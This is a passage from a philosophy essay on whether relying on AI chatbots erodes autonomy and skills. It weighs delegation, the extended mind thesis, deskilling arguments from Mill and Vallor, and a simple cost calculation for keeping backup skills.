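Defenders of delegation may reply that people can choose to let someone else decide. People leave investments to a fund manager and holidays to a spouse, and running one's own life surely includes choosing which decisions to make oneself. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that even submission can be autonomous if the person was competent and authorised it when it began or as it continues. By that standard, an employee exercises her autonomy when she leaves career planning to a chatbot because planning bores her and she thinks the chatbot will do it well enough.

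This defence works only for people who chose to delegate their judgement, and many users never make that choice. They ask for help with an email, then with a difficult conversation, and later with deciding whether to leave their partner. If Margondai and colleagues are right that people give up control in steps too small to notice, these users may never have authorised the whole arrangement. Under Walsh's condition, a user can still authorise it later by stopping to ask whether she wants to continue. But she must be able to answer no, which is another reason the ability to do without the chatbot matters.

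The most radical defence is that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor would recall it. They argued that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count outside it, so Otto's notebook is part of his memory. If a chatbot can be part of the employee's mind in the same way, she hasn't handed her thinking to anyone else.

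Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears about AI repeat old fears about writing. One of his examples is the Go players who learned from superhuman programs. He wants people to learn when to rely on AI and when to question it.

A chatbot fits the original argument less well than a notebook. Otto always had the notebook with him and trusted it automatically, and he had approved what was in it when he wrote it down. (Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the last condition was necessary.) The employee had never seen the career plan before the chatbot produced it, and the company that runs the chatbot can change overnight how it answers.

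AI can take over a wider range of thinking than writing or calculators could. Margondai and colleagues add that companies often design AI to keep people using it, and that a personalised system learns about its user, whereas a book never adapts to its reader. They acknowledge that a chatbot that stores nothing about its users doesn't adapt to them either.

Even if a chatbot were part of someone's mind, she might not be autonomous when she followed it. A compulsion is part of a person's mind, and it can still undermine her autonomy. We would still have to ask, as Frankfurt and Dworkin did, whether she endorses what this part of her mind does and can correct it. The extended mind argument does give her a claim against the company, because changing a chatbot that is part of how she thinks to favour a sponsor's courses would interfere with her mind, not just give her poor service.

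### Is it bad to lose a skill that AI does better?

Sharma and colleagues compare a chatbot user to a traveller who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. They don't consider the traveller disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only when she needs that skill to see her situation accurately, to know what matters to her or to act on it.

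Even an obsolete skill can be worth keeping in case the tool fails. Suppose that keeping the skill takes k hours of practice a year, that the tool fails at a critical moment with probability q in any year, and that being without the skill then costs L hours. As a backup, the skill is worth keeping if

q × L > k

If the employee would need 20 hours a year to stay good at planning campaigns, and has a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 hours to a failure, keeping the skill would save her only 3 hours on average. She might as well let it go. The calculation is very different for an airline pilot, because a failure could kill people and would leave no time for relearning.

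The sum also depends on other people being able to help. If most planners let the skill lapse and a popular chatbot fails for all of them at once, few will have a colleague who can step in. A profession may therefore want to keep more skill than any one member would find worthwhile, though not every member needs to keep it. A hospital, for example, needs some staff who can work without a given system, and staff can take turns practising.

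People may also need a skill to notice when AI gets something wrong. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) expect detecting errors to become a serious problem in science, because human reviewers may be unable to follow the reasoning behind research that AI carries out. A second AI could help check the work, but if both AIs share a bias, the second may confirm the first one's mistakes.

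The skill needed to check an answer depends on the task. A diner who can't cook can tell when soup is too salty, but checking a career plan or a diagnosis takes much the same thinking as making one.

Bengio and colleagues say that authenticity and agency both depend on planning and understanding, so a person who loses these skills may find it harder to run any part of her life. They also cite researchers who fear that weaker decision-making would leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, though they call such effects on society highly speculative. No experiment so far shows that using a chatbot for one kind of plan makes people worse at planning in general.

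The last consideration is the value of using one's own judgement, whatever the results. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". He thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that using it is part of a good life. On this view, the employee loses something by adopting the chatbot's plan, even if it is better than any she would have made.

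Shannon Vallor made a related argument in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that people learn to be fair, patient or brave by dealing with situations that require these virtues, so technology that handles those situations for them could leave them less able to act well. Her examples include robots that care for the sick and elderly. In a more everyday example, Sharma and colleagues found that some people asked Claude whether they or their partner was in the wrong, and accepted its verdict. Someone who settles every quarrel this way may never learn to judge fairly, even if the verdicts are fair.

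Vallor also thinks that technology could strengthen moral skills, and a chatbot could do so by asking what the partner might say in reply. It is unclear which effect is more common. The experiments on unaided performance tested people on solving fractions, writing essays and detecting polyps, and none tested whether they became worse at judging what is right.

These losses have to be weighed against what people gain. Practising one skill takes time from others, so nobody can keep them all. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI can make medical and scientific subjects easier to understand, which helps people make their own decisions. Someone who could never afford a careers adviser may learn from AI about choices she didn't know she had. Mill's argument also doesn't require her to use her judgement on everything, and formatting a CV does little to develop most people's individuality.

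The skills most worth protecting are therefore the ones people need to decide what they want. The employee would lose little autonomy if she could no longer write a sales plan but could still tell a good one from a bad one. Being unable to question her own goals would matter on nearly every account of autonomy, because she would need that ability to endorse a motive, examine where it came from or change her mind. She could also use AI to protect that ability. If the chatbot saves her a weekend of planning and she spends it shadowing an area manager, she may learn more about whether she wants the job than by writing the plan herself.
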